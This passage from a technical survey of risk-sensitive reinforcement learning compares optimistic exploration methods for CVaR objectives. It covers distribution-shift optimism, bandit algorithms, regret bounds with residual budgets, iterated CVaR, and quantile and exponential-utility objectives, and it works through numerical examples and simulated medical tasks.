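The agent gives up the risky action after about 29 visits, when its value drops below 5. The earlier estimate of 114 trials required p to be two standard errors above the critical value of 0.125. A c of 0.4 corresponds to only one standard error, because the standard error of an estimated probability of 0.2 is 0.4/√n. Halving the margin cuts the number of visits by a factor of four. With the 95% band, where c is 1.36, the agent would need about 328 visits. Each visit adds 3 to the regret, so the total is about 87 when c is 0.4 and about 980 when c is 1.36.

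*Robust Learning and Evaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Keramati, 2021) compares the shift with a bonus added directly to the CVaR, using a distribution with two outcomes. Suppose an action has returned 0 in half of 16 trials. The window runs from 0.1 to 0.35 and contains only zeros, so the optimistic CVaR is 0. A direct bonus of the standard size, the range of returns times h/α, would add 4. That optimism is pointless because the band puts p, the probability of returning 0, between 0.4 and 0.6, and the CVaR is 0 whenever p is at least 0.25. The shift thus responds to uncertainty about the objective, as a risk-averse explorer should, and computing it requires only a count.

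With a small c, the same feature can end exploration too early. Suppose p is 0.05, so the risky action is the better one, but the first trial returns 0. At c = 0.4 the window runs from 0.4 to 0.65, and the only recorded outcome is 0, so the action's value is 0 and the agent never tries it again. A zero on the second trial has the same effect. An agent that used the raw sample would therefore abandon the better action within two trials in about 10% of runs. The 95% band avoids this because the window is high enough to include V_max during the first three visits. A learned critic starts from an arbitrary spread of returns and changes gradually, which may reduce the problem, but that protection comes from the critic's initial weights rather than the operator.

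### What the optimism hides

As long as h is at least α, the window lies entirely above the worst α share of observed outcomes, so those outcomes could be arbitrarily bad without changing the action's value. This condition holds for the first (c/α)² visits. With c = 0.4, that is 2 visits for α = 0.25, 64 for α = 0.05 and 1,600 for α = 0.01. With the 95% band, it is 29 visits for α = 0.25 and about 18,400 for α = 0.01.

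This is a serious drawback for an agent that optimizes for the worst 1% of outcomes. An action that returns 0 in 1% of trials and 10 otherwise has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.01. With c = 0.4, the agent values this action at 10, the highest possible score, throughout the first 1,600 visits, although it will have received about 16 zeros by then. The estimate falls below the value of an action that always returns 5 only after 6,400 visits and about 64 zeros.

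Part of this delay is unavoidable, since rare events take many trials to measure. But the DKW band makes the delay longer than necessary because it has the same width everywhere, while an empirical distribution is more accurate near its ends. The standard error of an estimated probability of 0.01 is about 0.1/√n, so a shift of 0.4/√n is four standard errors there but only one at a probability of 0.2. A band that narrowed toward the tail and allowed a shift of one standard error would let the agent switch after about 400 visits.

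### The learning algorithm

In a task with several steps, the agent has to combine the shift with the distributional critic. The algorithm of Keramati and colleagues, CVaR-MDP, modifies C51, the critic that assigns a probability to each point on a fixed grid of returns. After each transition to a new state it takes these steps:

1. For every action available in the new state, read off the critic's return distribution and the number of earlier visits.
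2. Shift each distribution with the operator.
3. Pick the action whose shifted distribution has the highest CVaR.
4. Multiply that action's grid values by the discount factor, add the reward just received, and spread the shifted probabilities over the grid as C51 does.
5. Train the critic for the previous state and action toward the result, then take the action picked in step 3.

The algorithm needs no random actions. The shift at rarely visited later states also raises value estimates at earlier ones, because the training target includes it. In a chain of states where only the final outcome is random, the shifts add up, so two steps with shifts of 0.1 and 0.05 remove the lowest 15% of the distribution from the window at the start. This draws the agent toward distant states it has rarely visited, but it also means the agent ignores bad outcomes for longer. With 25 steps and c = 0.5, each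 action on the path needs more than 2,500 visits before the worst quarter of final outcomes affects the value at the start, compared with more than four visits for a single step.

In large or continuous state spaces, the algorithm uses pseudo-counts, with a neural network called realNVP as the density model. The count depends on the prediction gain PG, the increase in the log-probability of a state-action pair when the model trains on it once more:

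$$\hat N=\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\kappa\,t^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{PG}^{+}\big)-1}$$

Here t is the number of training steps so far and κ is a constant. The factor t^(−1/2) makes the counts grow over time even if the gain stays the same.

The agent needs the counts for all actions before it chooses one. Training the model separately on each action would be slow, so Keramati and colleagues approximate the gain by the learning rate times the squared gradient of the log-probability. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased but report that it works well in practice.

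The resulting counts are hard to interpret as numbers of visits. In the two medical simulators described below, κ is 10⁻⁵, so a pair whose probability would double after one more observation gets a count of about 144,000 at the first training step and a higher count later. A noticeable shift requires a far larger estimated gain, which the squared gradient of a network with many weights may well produce. The scale of the count then depends on tuning, and a value such as c = 0.5 no longer corresponds to any confidence level.

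### What the theorems cover

Keramati and colleagues proved two results about the operator when it is used to evaluate a fixed policy. The first is that the operator is a non-expansion, meaning that applying it to two return distributions never increases the Cramér distance between them (the square root of the integral of the squared gap between their cumulative distribution functions). Subtracting the same amount from both functions leaves the gap unchanged, and cutting them off at zero cannot widen it. An ordinary distributional update multiplies this distance by at most √γ, so the update and the shift together do the same. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single distribution, whatever the starting guess.

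The second result is an optimism guarantee for finitely many states and actions, a fixed batch of data, and a model estimated from that batch. If c is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the CVaR computed from the limiting distribution is at least as high as the policy's true CVaR for all states, actions and risk levels at once. The proof must account for errors in both the estimated transitions and the rewards. Doing so directly makes c grow with the square root of the number of states, but a finer argument over a grid of return values reduces this to logarithmic growth.

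The required c is still much larger than the values in the experiments. For 25 states, two actions and 95% confidence, the inequality in the proof requires a c of about 5, even with the most favourable choice of grid. Keramati and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 on a problem of that size. With c at 5 and α at 0.25, the agent would ignore the worst quarter of outcomes for the first 400 visits to each action. The theorem therefore shows that the operator can be optimistic, but the theorem does not apply to the agents they tested.

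The theorems also do not cover control, where the agent improves its policy as it learns. Convergence proofs for distributional methods assume that the agent picks actions by their mean return, and Keramati and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for risk-sensitive action selection. They do not prove a regret bound or a limit on the number of episodes the agent needs. Regret bounds for CVaR in multi-step problems were later proved for other algorithms.

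Even with unlimited data, the method may not find the best policy. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, list it among several methods that, according to a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik, learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor iterated CVaR. Keramati and colleagues consider only policies that ignore the past, but a small example shows that their rule can miss the best policy even among these.

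Suppose three episodes in four end at once with a return of 20. The fourth leads to the choice between the safe and the risky action, and the agent already knows that p is 0.2. With α at 0.25, the worst quarter of episodes are exactly those that reach the choice, so the CVaR of the whole episode is the mean return from that state, which is 8 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one. But the algorithm compares the CVaR of what follows the choice, which is 2 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one, so it picks the safe action and gets a whole-episode CVaR of 5 instead of 8. Neither policy depends on the past, so the loss comes from applying CVaR separately in each state. Exact methods avoid this loss by tracking a residual budget.

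### Machine replacement and HIV treatment

Keramati and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks and averaged the results over 10 runs. In the first, the agent manages a machine through a chain of 25 states. Replacing the machine ends the episode, at an average cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Before the last state, keeping the machine costs almost nothing and leads to the next state. In the last state, replacing it costs about 10 with little variation, while keeping it costs 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Keeping it has the lower average cost, but the worst quarter of outcomes then costs about 20.7 on average, compared with about 10.4 for replacement, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 should replace it.

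To discover this, the agent has to reach the last state often, which means keeping the machine 24 times in a row. The main comparison is with an ε-greedy agent, which learns the same kind of distribution and picks the action with the highest CVaR, except that it acts at random with probability ε. Its best schedule lowered ε from 0.9 to 0.1. Because replacing the machine even once ends the episode, an ε-greedy agent trying to reach the last state succeeds about six times in ten million attempts at ε = 0.9, and 29% of the time at ε = 0.1. The optimistic agent can head for the last state deliberately. It converged quickly to the best possible CVaR, while the ε-greedy agent was much slower. The optimistic agent also had an advantage at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

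The second task is a simulator of HIV treatment. The agent observes six continuous measurements of a patient and, every 20 days, gives one of two types of drug, both or neither, for a total of 50 decisions. The original simulator is deterministic, so CVaR and the mean would have led to the same policy. Keramati and colleagues therefore added noise to the effect of each drug. The optimistic agent clearly outperformed both the ε-greedy agent and a second baseline, which combined random exploration with an implicit quantile network, a critic that can output any requested quantile of the return. Keramati and colleagues reported learning curves but no table of final scores. They also picked the best of seven values of c on the same simulator they used for the reported results, though they tuned the random-exploration schedules there as well.

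### Diabetes treatment

The diabetes experiment provides the best evidence because it separates tuning from testing. It uses an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration approved as a substitute for some pre-clinical trials. Each episode covers ten hours with four meals. The agent chooses one of six insulin doses at the start and after each meal. It loses reward as blood glucose moves away from a target, twice as fast below the target as above it. Keramati and colleagues added random errors to the dose and delayed the injection by up to 15 minutes. They tuned both agents on one virtual adult, chose c = 0.5, and then ran the agents unchanged on three others.

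On these three patients, the optimistic agent's CVaR at α = 0.25 was equal to or significantly better than that of the ε-greedy agent. Keramati and colleagues also recorded the share of training episodes with severely low or high blood glucose:

| Virtual patient | ε-greedy agent | Optimistic agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 | 63% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 | 39% |
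| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 | 48% |

The 95% intervals are clearly separated for adults 3 and 5 and just touch for adult 4. Keramati and colleagues present the reduction as a side benefit of faster learning, since nothing in the algorithm steers the agent away from harm during training. The comparison also favours the optimistic agent, because an ε-greedy agent keeps giving random doses however much it has learned.

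All the baselines that produced usable results explore at random. Keramati and colleagues also tried an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network alongside a critic and maximises the average return subject to a limit on CVaR. Despite what they call their best efforts, they could not make it perform well even on machine replacement, so they left it out of the other tasks. The experiments therefore show that directed exploration finds good CVaR policies faster than random exploration, but not that shifting the distribution works better than other directed methods, such as a count-based bonus added to the CVaR or an ensemble. They also left out agents that maximise the mean return, on the grounds that such agents pursue a different goal. Testing one with the same optimism would have shown how much the risk-averse objective contributed in the medical simulators.

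### The same band in bandit problems

The comparison with direct bonuses exists for bandits, which are problems with a single repeated decision among several actions, or arms. Here each reward is a complete return, so the difficulties with multi-step policies disappear. Tamkin, Keramati, Dann and Brunskill presented an algorithm called CVaR-UCB at a 2019 workshop. In every round it shifts each arm's empirical distribution by the width of the DKW band and pulls the arm with the highest resulting CVaR. Liang (2021), in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*, a set of seminar slides named after the workshop paper, sets out the regret bound. For rewards between 0 and U, it is

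$$\text{Regret}(n)\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{4U^2\ln(\sqrt2\,n)}{\alpha^2\Delta_i}+3\sum_i\Delta_i$$

Here n is the number of rounds and Δ_i is the gap between the best arm's CVaR and that of arm i. The proof uses the fact that, while the band holds, an arm's optimistic CVaR exceeds its true CVaR by at most 2U/α times the width of the band. Once arm i has been pulled enough for this excess to fall below Δ_i, its optimistic CVaR is lower than the best arm's, so the algorithm stops pulling it.

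Regret grows only logarithmically with n, as in the best-known results for the mean, and setting α = 1 recovers those results up to lower-order terms. But the bound is loose for small α. For example, with the safe and the risky action as arms, U = 10, α = 0.25 and a gap of 3, the bound exceeds the regret of always choosing the wrong arm for about the first 6,500 rounds.

CVaR-UCB performed much better in simulations than the theory suggested. Tamkin and colleagues found that it had about a tenth of the regret of U-UCB, an earlier algorithm that adds a bonus to the sample CVaR and has a bound of the same form. They also tested ε-greedy exploration, a variant of U-UCB with a different confidence bound, and an algorithm designed to identify the best arm. The test problems had three arms with truncated normal rewards, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.05, and each algorithm ran 15 times. Keramati's thesis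 notes that CVaR-UCB's results vary more between runs, since its optimism depends on the values it draws as well as how many it draws. The tests set δ to 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a c of about 2.2, so they used a real confidence band, unlike the multi-step experiments.

Liang and Luo later explained part of the difference between theory and simulation. Their bound replaces U, the full range of rewards, with a quantile of the arm's distribution slightly above α. If rewards are uniform and the gap is small, this quantile is about αU, which cancels the 1/α² in the older bound. The bound does not improve for the risky action, because the relevant quantile is already 10. In their simulations, CVaR-UCB again had lower regret than algorithms that add a bonus directly, including one whose bonus they had tightened.

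Random sampling from a posterior is another way to explore in these problems. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) uses it to pick arms, with the same definition of CVaR regret. According to Liang and Luo, its algorithm for bounded rewards was the first to reach the lowest possible regret for CVaR bandits in the long run, which CVaR-UCB has not been shown to do. However, CVaR-UCB needs less computation and memory, because it can update its estimates incrementally and does not have to maintain a posterior over distributions. It also needs only an upper limit on rewards, so losses can be unbounded.

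Other work extends the approach to larger sets of choices. In *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2021), the agent picks several arms at once and is judged by the CVaR of their combined outcome. Each arm has its own confidence band, and the possible overestimate for a combination grows with the sum of the bands' widths, much as the shifts add up along a chain of states. In *Distributionally-Aware Kernelized Bandit Problems for Risk Aversion*, Takemori (2022) models a family of outcome distributions with kernels, which measure the similarity between choices. This avoids specifying the random variables behind the environment. Earlier methods can have large regret when there are many such variables.

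## Exploring with bonuses and a residual budget: what is proved

Later algorithms, unlike the method of Keramati and colleagues, have regret bounds for multi-step tasks. They optimise static CVaR by tracking the reward collected so far, and explore with bonuses whose size comes from a proof.

### Why past reward matters

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, constructed a two-step problem that no policy without memory can solve. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. With α at 0.25, the policies compare as follows:

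| Choice in the second step | Returns and their probabilities | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Always safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

After a first reward of 1, the safe action guarantees a total of 1.5. After a first reward of 0, it guarantees only 0.5, so the agent does better by gambling. The agent is in the same state in both cases, so it has to remember the first reward to choose the right action.

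It doesn't have to remember the whole history. The definition of CVaR contains a trial threshold, here written b, and the best achievable CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{*}_{\alpha}=\max_{b}\Big\{b-\frac1\alpha\,\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(b-R)^{+}\big]\Big\}$$

where R is the return of the episode. For a fixed b, the inner problem is to minimise an expected shortfall, and dynamic programming can minimise expected values one step at a time. The agent starts with a residual budget of b and subtracts each reward from it. Let V_h(s, b) be the lowest expected shortfall at the end of the episode, starting from step h in state s with residual budget b. Then

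$$V_h(s,b)=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s',\,b-r)\big],\qquad V_{H+1}(s,b)=\max(b,0)$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The agent solves this backward from the last step and then picks the best starting budget. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the resulting policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history.

In the two-step problem, the calculation gives these results:

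| Starting budget b | After 0 | After 1 | Expected shortfall | b minus shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe | Either | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Risky | Either | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 1 | Risky | Either | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Risky | Safe | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Risky | Risky | 0.5625 | −0.25 |

The best budget is 1.5, which recovers the policy with memory. The values in the last column fall as the budget increases from 0.5 to 1, then rise again, so a search that only moved uphill from 0.5 would never reach 1.5. Practical versions of these algorithms therefore check a grid of budgets.

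A plan that is optimal under static CVaR may be optimal only when judged from the start of the episode. Suppose the first reward is 0 and the agent recomputes the CVaR of the remaining rewards. The safe action scores 0.5 and the risky one scores 0, so the agent would abandon its plan and take the safe action.

### Subtracting a bonus from the shortfall

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, turned this calculation into a learning algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. The agent knows the reward distributions but has to learn the transition probabilities. Each episode has five steps:

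1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts of past transitions.
2. Work backward from the end of the episode. For every state, budget and action, compute the expected shortfall under the estimated transitions and subtract a bonus. Keep the action with the lowest result, and replace negative values with zero.
3. Choose the starting budget that maximises b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
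4. Play the episode, choosing each action from the current state and residual budget and subtracting each reward from the budget.
5. Add the new transitions to the counts.

The simplest bonus is the usual count bonus, √(L/N(s, a)), where L is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the problem and the required confidence. This bonus is the same for every budget because the agent knows exactly how a reward changes its budget and doesn't need to explore to learn it.

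A shortfall is a loss, so a low estimate of it is optimistic about the return, although Wang, Kallus and Sun call the reduced shortfall "pessimistic" because it lies below the true value. In the two-step problem, subtracting a bonus of 0.05 from the shortfall of 0.1875 raises the estimated CVaR from 0.75 to 0.95. The algorithm therefore favors unfamiliar actions, as the combined rule requires.

The same arithmetic explains why learning is harder when α is small. When divided by α, an error of 0.05 in the shortfall becomes an error of 0.2 in the CVaR if α is 0.25, and an error of 1 if α is 0.05.

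### The least regret any algorithm can achieve

The bounds for static CVaR below assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Wang, Kallus and Sun proved that for any α below one half and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least of order √(SAK/α), once K is large enough.

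The proof starts from two actions that are hard to tell apart. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α, the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, and both otherwise give 0. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the chances of a zero are 5% and 4%. For the first action, the worst 5% of outcomes are all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. For the second, zeros make up four fifths of the worst 5%, so the CVaR is 0.2.

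Distinguishing the two takes on the order of α/ε² trials, which is 500 here. In terms of the CVaR gap Δ = ε/α, this is 1/(αΔ²). Detecting an equally large gap between two means takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, or 25. The extra factor of 1/α is statistical, so better exploration cannot remove it.

To extend the result to several steps, Wang, Kallus and Sun use a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end state and only the last step gives a reward. The agent then faces a bandit problem with exponentially many arms.

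### From 1/α to its square root

In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bastani, Shen and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR in multi-step problems. Their algorithm adds an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward. It moves some of the estimated probability of each real next state to the imaginary one, and also shifts the reward distributions optimistically. This puts the optimism into the model, much as Keramati and colleagues put it into the return distribution. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, the regret bound is of order √(S³AHK)/α.

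CVaR-UCBVI with the simple bonus reduces this to √(SAHK)/α. A second bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, removes the dependence on H from the leading term. Bernstein's inequality gives a narrower error margin when the quantity being estimated varies little, so the bonus for a state and action depends on how much the estimated shortfall varies between possible next states. By the law of total variance, these one-step variances add up to the variance of the whole episode's shortfall. That shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1 regardless of episode length. The resulting bound is √(SAK)/α.

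This still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/√α. To see where the factor comes from, let Y be the shortfall of an episode and W the estimation width, the gap between the true expected shortfall of the agent's policy and the agent's low estimate of it. Because that estimate is optimistic about CVaR, the regret in one episode is at most W/α. Ignoring smaller terms, the widths add up over K episodes to about

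$$\sqrt{SA\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}(Y_k)}$$

If each variance is at most 1, the sum is at most √(SAK), and dividing by α gives the 2023 bound. If each variance were about α, the sum would be about √(αSAK), and dividing by α would give √(SAK/α), which matches the lower bound.

A variance of about α is plausible because, if the budget is close to the α-quantile of the return, the agent falls short of it in only about an α share of episodes. But Wang, Kallus and Sun could guarantee such a budget only if the returns of every policy have a continuous distribution whose density stays above a fixed minimum. Any task that pays only 0 or 10 violates this condition. In such tasks, the quantile may be impossible to estimate. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a median of 0 by the usual definition, but the sample median of any odd number of tosses is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun left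 open whether the condition could be dropped.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, a preprint from August 2026, claims that it can, with no change to the algorithm. The main step avoids the quantile altogether. A budget of 0 is always available, and since rewards are never negative, it produces no shortfall and an objective of 0. The budget b̂ that the agent chooses must look at least as good, so b̂ − V̂/α ≥ 0, where V̂ is the estimated shortfall. It follows that V̂ is at most αb̂, and so at most α. The true expected shortfall is V̂ + W. And because Y lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than Y itself, which gives

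$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\le\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\le\mathbb{E}[Y]=\hat V+W\le\alpha+W$$

The variance of the shortfall is therefore at most α plus the estimation width. Over K episodes, the sum of the widths grows like √K, which becomes negligible next to αK. The argument also works for discrete distributions, because returns exactly equal to the budget add nothing to the shortfall.

The new step is short enough to check by hand, but the paper is a single-author preprint, and the rest of its proof relies on inequalities from the appendix of the 2023 paper. The proof also still assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action as stated, because the agent there has to learn how often the risky action gives no reward. The problem can be rewritten so that the risky action leads to a "good" or a "bad" state with a known reward,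 and the agent has to learn the transition probabilities instead. This adds many states when there are many possible rewards. The older algorithm of Bastani and colleagues learns the reward distributions directly, but its bound is weaker.

### The price of caution

If total regret scales as √(SAK/α), average regret per episode scales as √(SA/(αK)). Keeping this average fixed while lowering α from 1 to 0.05 requires 20 times as many episodes. The table applies the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, to a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05.

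| Result | Condition on returns | Leading term | Episodes until the average is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Maximum return possible | √(S³AHK)/α | 1.6 billion |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | None | √(SAHK)/α | 16 million |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | None | √(SAK)/α | 1.6 million |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | Density above a minimum | √(SAK/α) | 80,000 |
| Chen, same algorithm | None | √(SAK/α) | 80,000 |
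| Risk-neutral case (α = 1) | None | √(SAK) | 4,000 |

The figure of 80,000 is too hopeful, because the smaller terms are large in practice. Chen's full bound, without constants and logarithms, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}+\frac{SAH\,K^{1/4}+S^2AH}{\alpha}$$

The first term overtakes the second only when K exceeds S²A²H⁴/α². In the example, that takes about 6.4 billion episodes, against 16 million for a risk-neutral agent. By then, the first term corresponds to an average regret of less than 0.0004, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn. With all three terms included, average regret reaches 0.1 after about 5.3 million episodes, and the first term accounts for an eighth of it. If the theorem's constants and logarithms are restored, at 95% confidence, the crossover rises to around 10²¹ episodes.

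These guarantees cover even the hardest problems, and the constants in such proofs are rarely optimized, so the algorithm may learn much faster on an ordinary task. It isn't known whether the smaller terms are unavoidable, and the figure of billions of episodes may only reflect a loose proof. But the factor of 20 due to caution also appears in the lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid it on the hardest problems.

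Computation is also an obstacle. Wang, Kallus and Sun round rewards up to a grid with spacing η to keep the number of budgets finite. The running time is of order S²AHK/η², and rounding adds at most KHη/α to the regret. They suggest a spacing of 1/√K, which makes the running time grow with K². In the example, the rounding term would then be 200√K, about seven times the leading term of 28√K. Reducing it to the size of the leading term would take a grid seven times finer and 50 times as much computation. This problem doesn't arise if the rewards already lie on a coarse grid, such as multiples of 0.1, because the agent then needs no rounding.

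Wang, Kallus and Sun overstate the result when they describe low CVaR regret as a guarantee of safe exploration. The bound limits total regret over all episodes, so it allows thousands of bad episodes early on. Across repeated training runs, it holds except with a chosen failure probability, and it does not otherwise control the tail of the regret.

### Other objectives for the whole return

Bastani and colleagues proved their bound for a wider class of objectives, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return. CVaR belongs to this class and gives equal weight to every quantile below α and none to the rest. They also showed that, for every objective in the class, the agent needs to know only the current state, the step and the reward so far to act optimally. In the regret bound, the largest weight on any quantile replaces the factor 1/α, so the bound excludes value at risk, which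 puts all its weight on a single quantile. The bound also assumes that the agent can compute the best policy for any given model, and methods for doing this exist for CVaR.

Wang, Liang and colleagues generalised the budget instead. They consider optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

$$\max_b\big\{b+\mathbb{E}[u(R-b)]\big\}$$

for a utility function u. Choosing u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR, and other choices give a trade-off between mean and variance or the entropic risk measure, which is based on exponential utility. The agent again tracks a residual budget, and its only reward comes at the end, when it receives the utility of the final result. This is an ordinary risk-neutral problem with one extra state variable, so any optimistic algorithm that has a regret bound for that problem can solve it. The regret is at most the algorithm's normalised regret multiplied by the largest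 absolute value of u between −1 and 1. For CVaR, that factor is 1/α.

This reduction extends the theory beyond problems whose states fit in a small table. It covers, for example, problems where the agent's observations include a lot of change that its actions cannot affect, if the return can take only finitely many values. The algorithm for that case, GOLF, needs too much computation to run in practice. Chen shows that the reduction also achieves the better dependence on α without a continuity condition, if the underlying algorithm's regret shrinks when the shortfall varies less.

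Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the reduction on the two-step problem, with 10 runs per method. At α = 0.25, the optimistic algorithm reached a CVaR of 0.75 ± 0.02, the best possible value, while the best policy without memory achieves 0.5. They also trained neural networks with three policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not explore strategically. These methods tended to settle on a policy without memory after about 2,000 training steps and found the better one only after about 8,000. This suggests an agent may need time to learn to use its budget even when the budget is part of its input. Only one decision matters in this problem, so the test confirms the theory but shows little about larger tasks.

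Ni, Liu and Lai studied reward-free exploration for CVaR in 2024. The agent first explores without any reward, then uses the data to plan for rewards it receives later. Chen points out that the guarantee concerns the quality of the final policy, so it is not comparable with a regret bound. Such a guarantee suits a simulator, where bad episodes during exploration do no harm.

### Applying CVaR at every step

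Iterated CVaR removes the need for memory by changing the objective. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of an action as

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

where s′ is the random next state and V is the value of the best action there. The agent evaluates each step as if one of the worst α share of transitions were about to happen, and then does the same at the next step. The best policy depends only on the current state and step, and the agent never wants to abandon it midway. In the two-step problem, an agent with this objective would always play safe, because it compares 0.5 with 0 whatever the first reward was. Its static CVaR would be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

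Which objective is better depends on the application. Du and colleagues recommend static CVaR where bad outcomes are costly but not fatal, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every moment. Their example for iterated CVaR is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any time. It should never enter a state where a single failure would make it crash, however well the flight has gone so far.

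This caution can be extremely expensive to learn. Du and colleagues use a bonus of (H/α)√(L/N), and with up to one unit of reward per step their regret bound is, apart from logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\right\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{HAK}}{\alpha}$$

Here w_min is the smallest probability with which any policy visits a state that it can reach. With 10 steps and α = 0.05, the second option in the brackets is about 716,000. It is this large because a chain of nine bad transitions, each with a probability of 5%, can determine the value at the start, even though the chain has a probability of only about 2 in a trillion. If w_min is 1 in 10,000, the first option limits the factor to 100. The lower bound also depends on rare states, so a better algorithm cannot remove this dependence.

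As α approaches 0, the goal becomes to maximise the worst possible total reward. This extreme case is easier in one respect, since Du and colleagues found an algorithm whose regret eventually stops growing. The worst case depends only on which transitions are possible, so the agent doesn't have to estimate their probabilities.

Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, extended the analysis to any iterated risk measure that changes at a limited rate when the distribution changes. Their regret bound multiplies these rates across steps. For CVaR the rate is 1/α, so the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. It is looser for CVaR than Du and colleagues' bound. According to Liang and Luo, *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) also has a tighter bound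 for the utility-based family used by Wang, Liang and colleagues, which it applies at every step.

Liang and Luo also compared two optimistic algorithms. One adds a bonus to the value, and the other picks the most favourable transition probabilities within a margin of error around the estimates. Their test had five steps, five actions and α = 0.05. Four of the actions led to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the fifth almost always gave 0.4. Over 10,000 episodes and five runs, the algorithm that picks favourable transition probabilities had lower regret than the one that adds a bonus. The regret of a risk-neutral algorithm kept growing linearly, because the action with the highest mean reward is not the best one under the risk-averse objective. The comparison covers only one small problem, which was designed to separate risk-averse from risk-neutral agents.

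### Quantiles and exponential utility

An agent could also maximise a single quantile of the return, known as value at risk. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian studied this objective in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (August 2026), using an algorithm called UCB-BQRL. It keeps a set of plausible transition models and plans for the most favourable one. Because a quantile can jump when probabilities change slightly, the algorithm averages the quantiles just below the target level and narrows this range as data accumulate.

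Apart from logarithms, their regret bound is of order

$$e^{\alpha/\rho}+H^2\sqrt{SAK}$$

where ρ measures how close the quantile is to jumping. For a single policy, this is α minus the probability of a return below the quantile, and ρ is the smallest such value over all deterministic policies. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, with α = 0.25 and a 20% chance of a zero, ρ is 0.05 and the first term is about 150. If the chance of a zero is 24%, ρ is 0.01 and the term is about 72 billion. CVaR changes smoothly between these cases, from 2 to 0.4. The difficulty is partly inherent, since Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (H/ρ)√(AK).

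Even in a known environment, computing the quantile exactly can be intractable. The problem has been proved PP-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for a fixed policy with two states and one action. When rewards differ between steps, two states can produce up to 2ᴴ different totals. The regret bound assumes that the agent can plan exactly, so it measures the data the agent needs, not the computation.

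Exponential utility has the opposite strengths. The entropic risk measure scores a return R as

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

with a negative β for a risk-averse agent. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the objective splits into steps without a budget. Wang, Liang and colleagues confirmed that a policy without memory is optimal for this measure in their two-step problem.

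Learning with this measure can be difficult because, according to Liang and Luo, its sensitivity to errors in the distribution can be as high as (e^{|β|M} − 1)/|β|, where M is the range of the return. With β = −1, this is about 1.7 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 10. If each step can add as much as one unit of reward, the range grows with the horizon and the sensitivity grows exponentially. Fei and colleagues proved the first regret bound for this objective in 2020, and in a 2021 paper they removed a factor exponential in the episode length. Bastani and colleagues consider the measure a narrow choice that few practitioners use. An agent that uses it avoids the residual budget, but its caution is set through β, which does not directly correspond to a share of bad outcomes.

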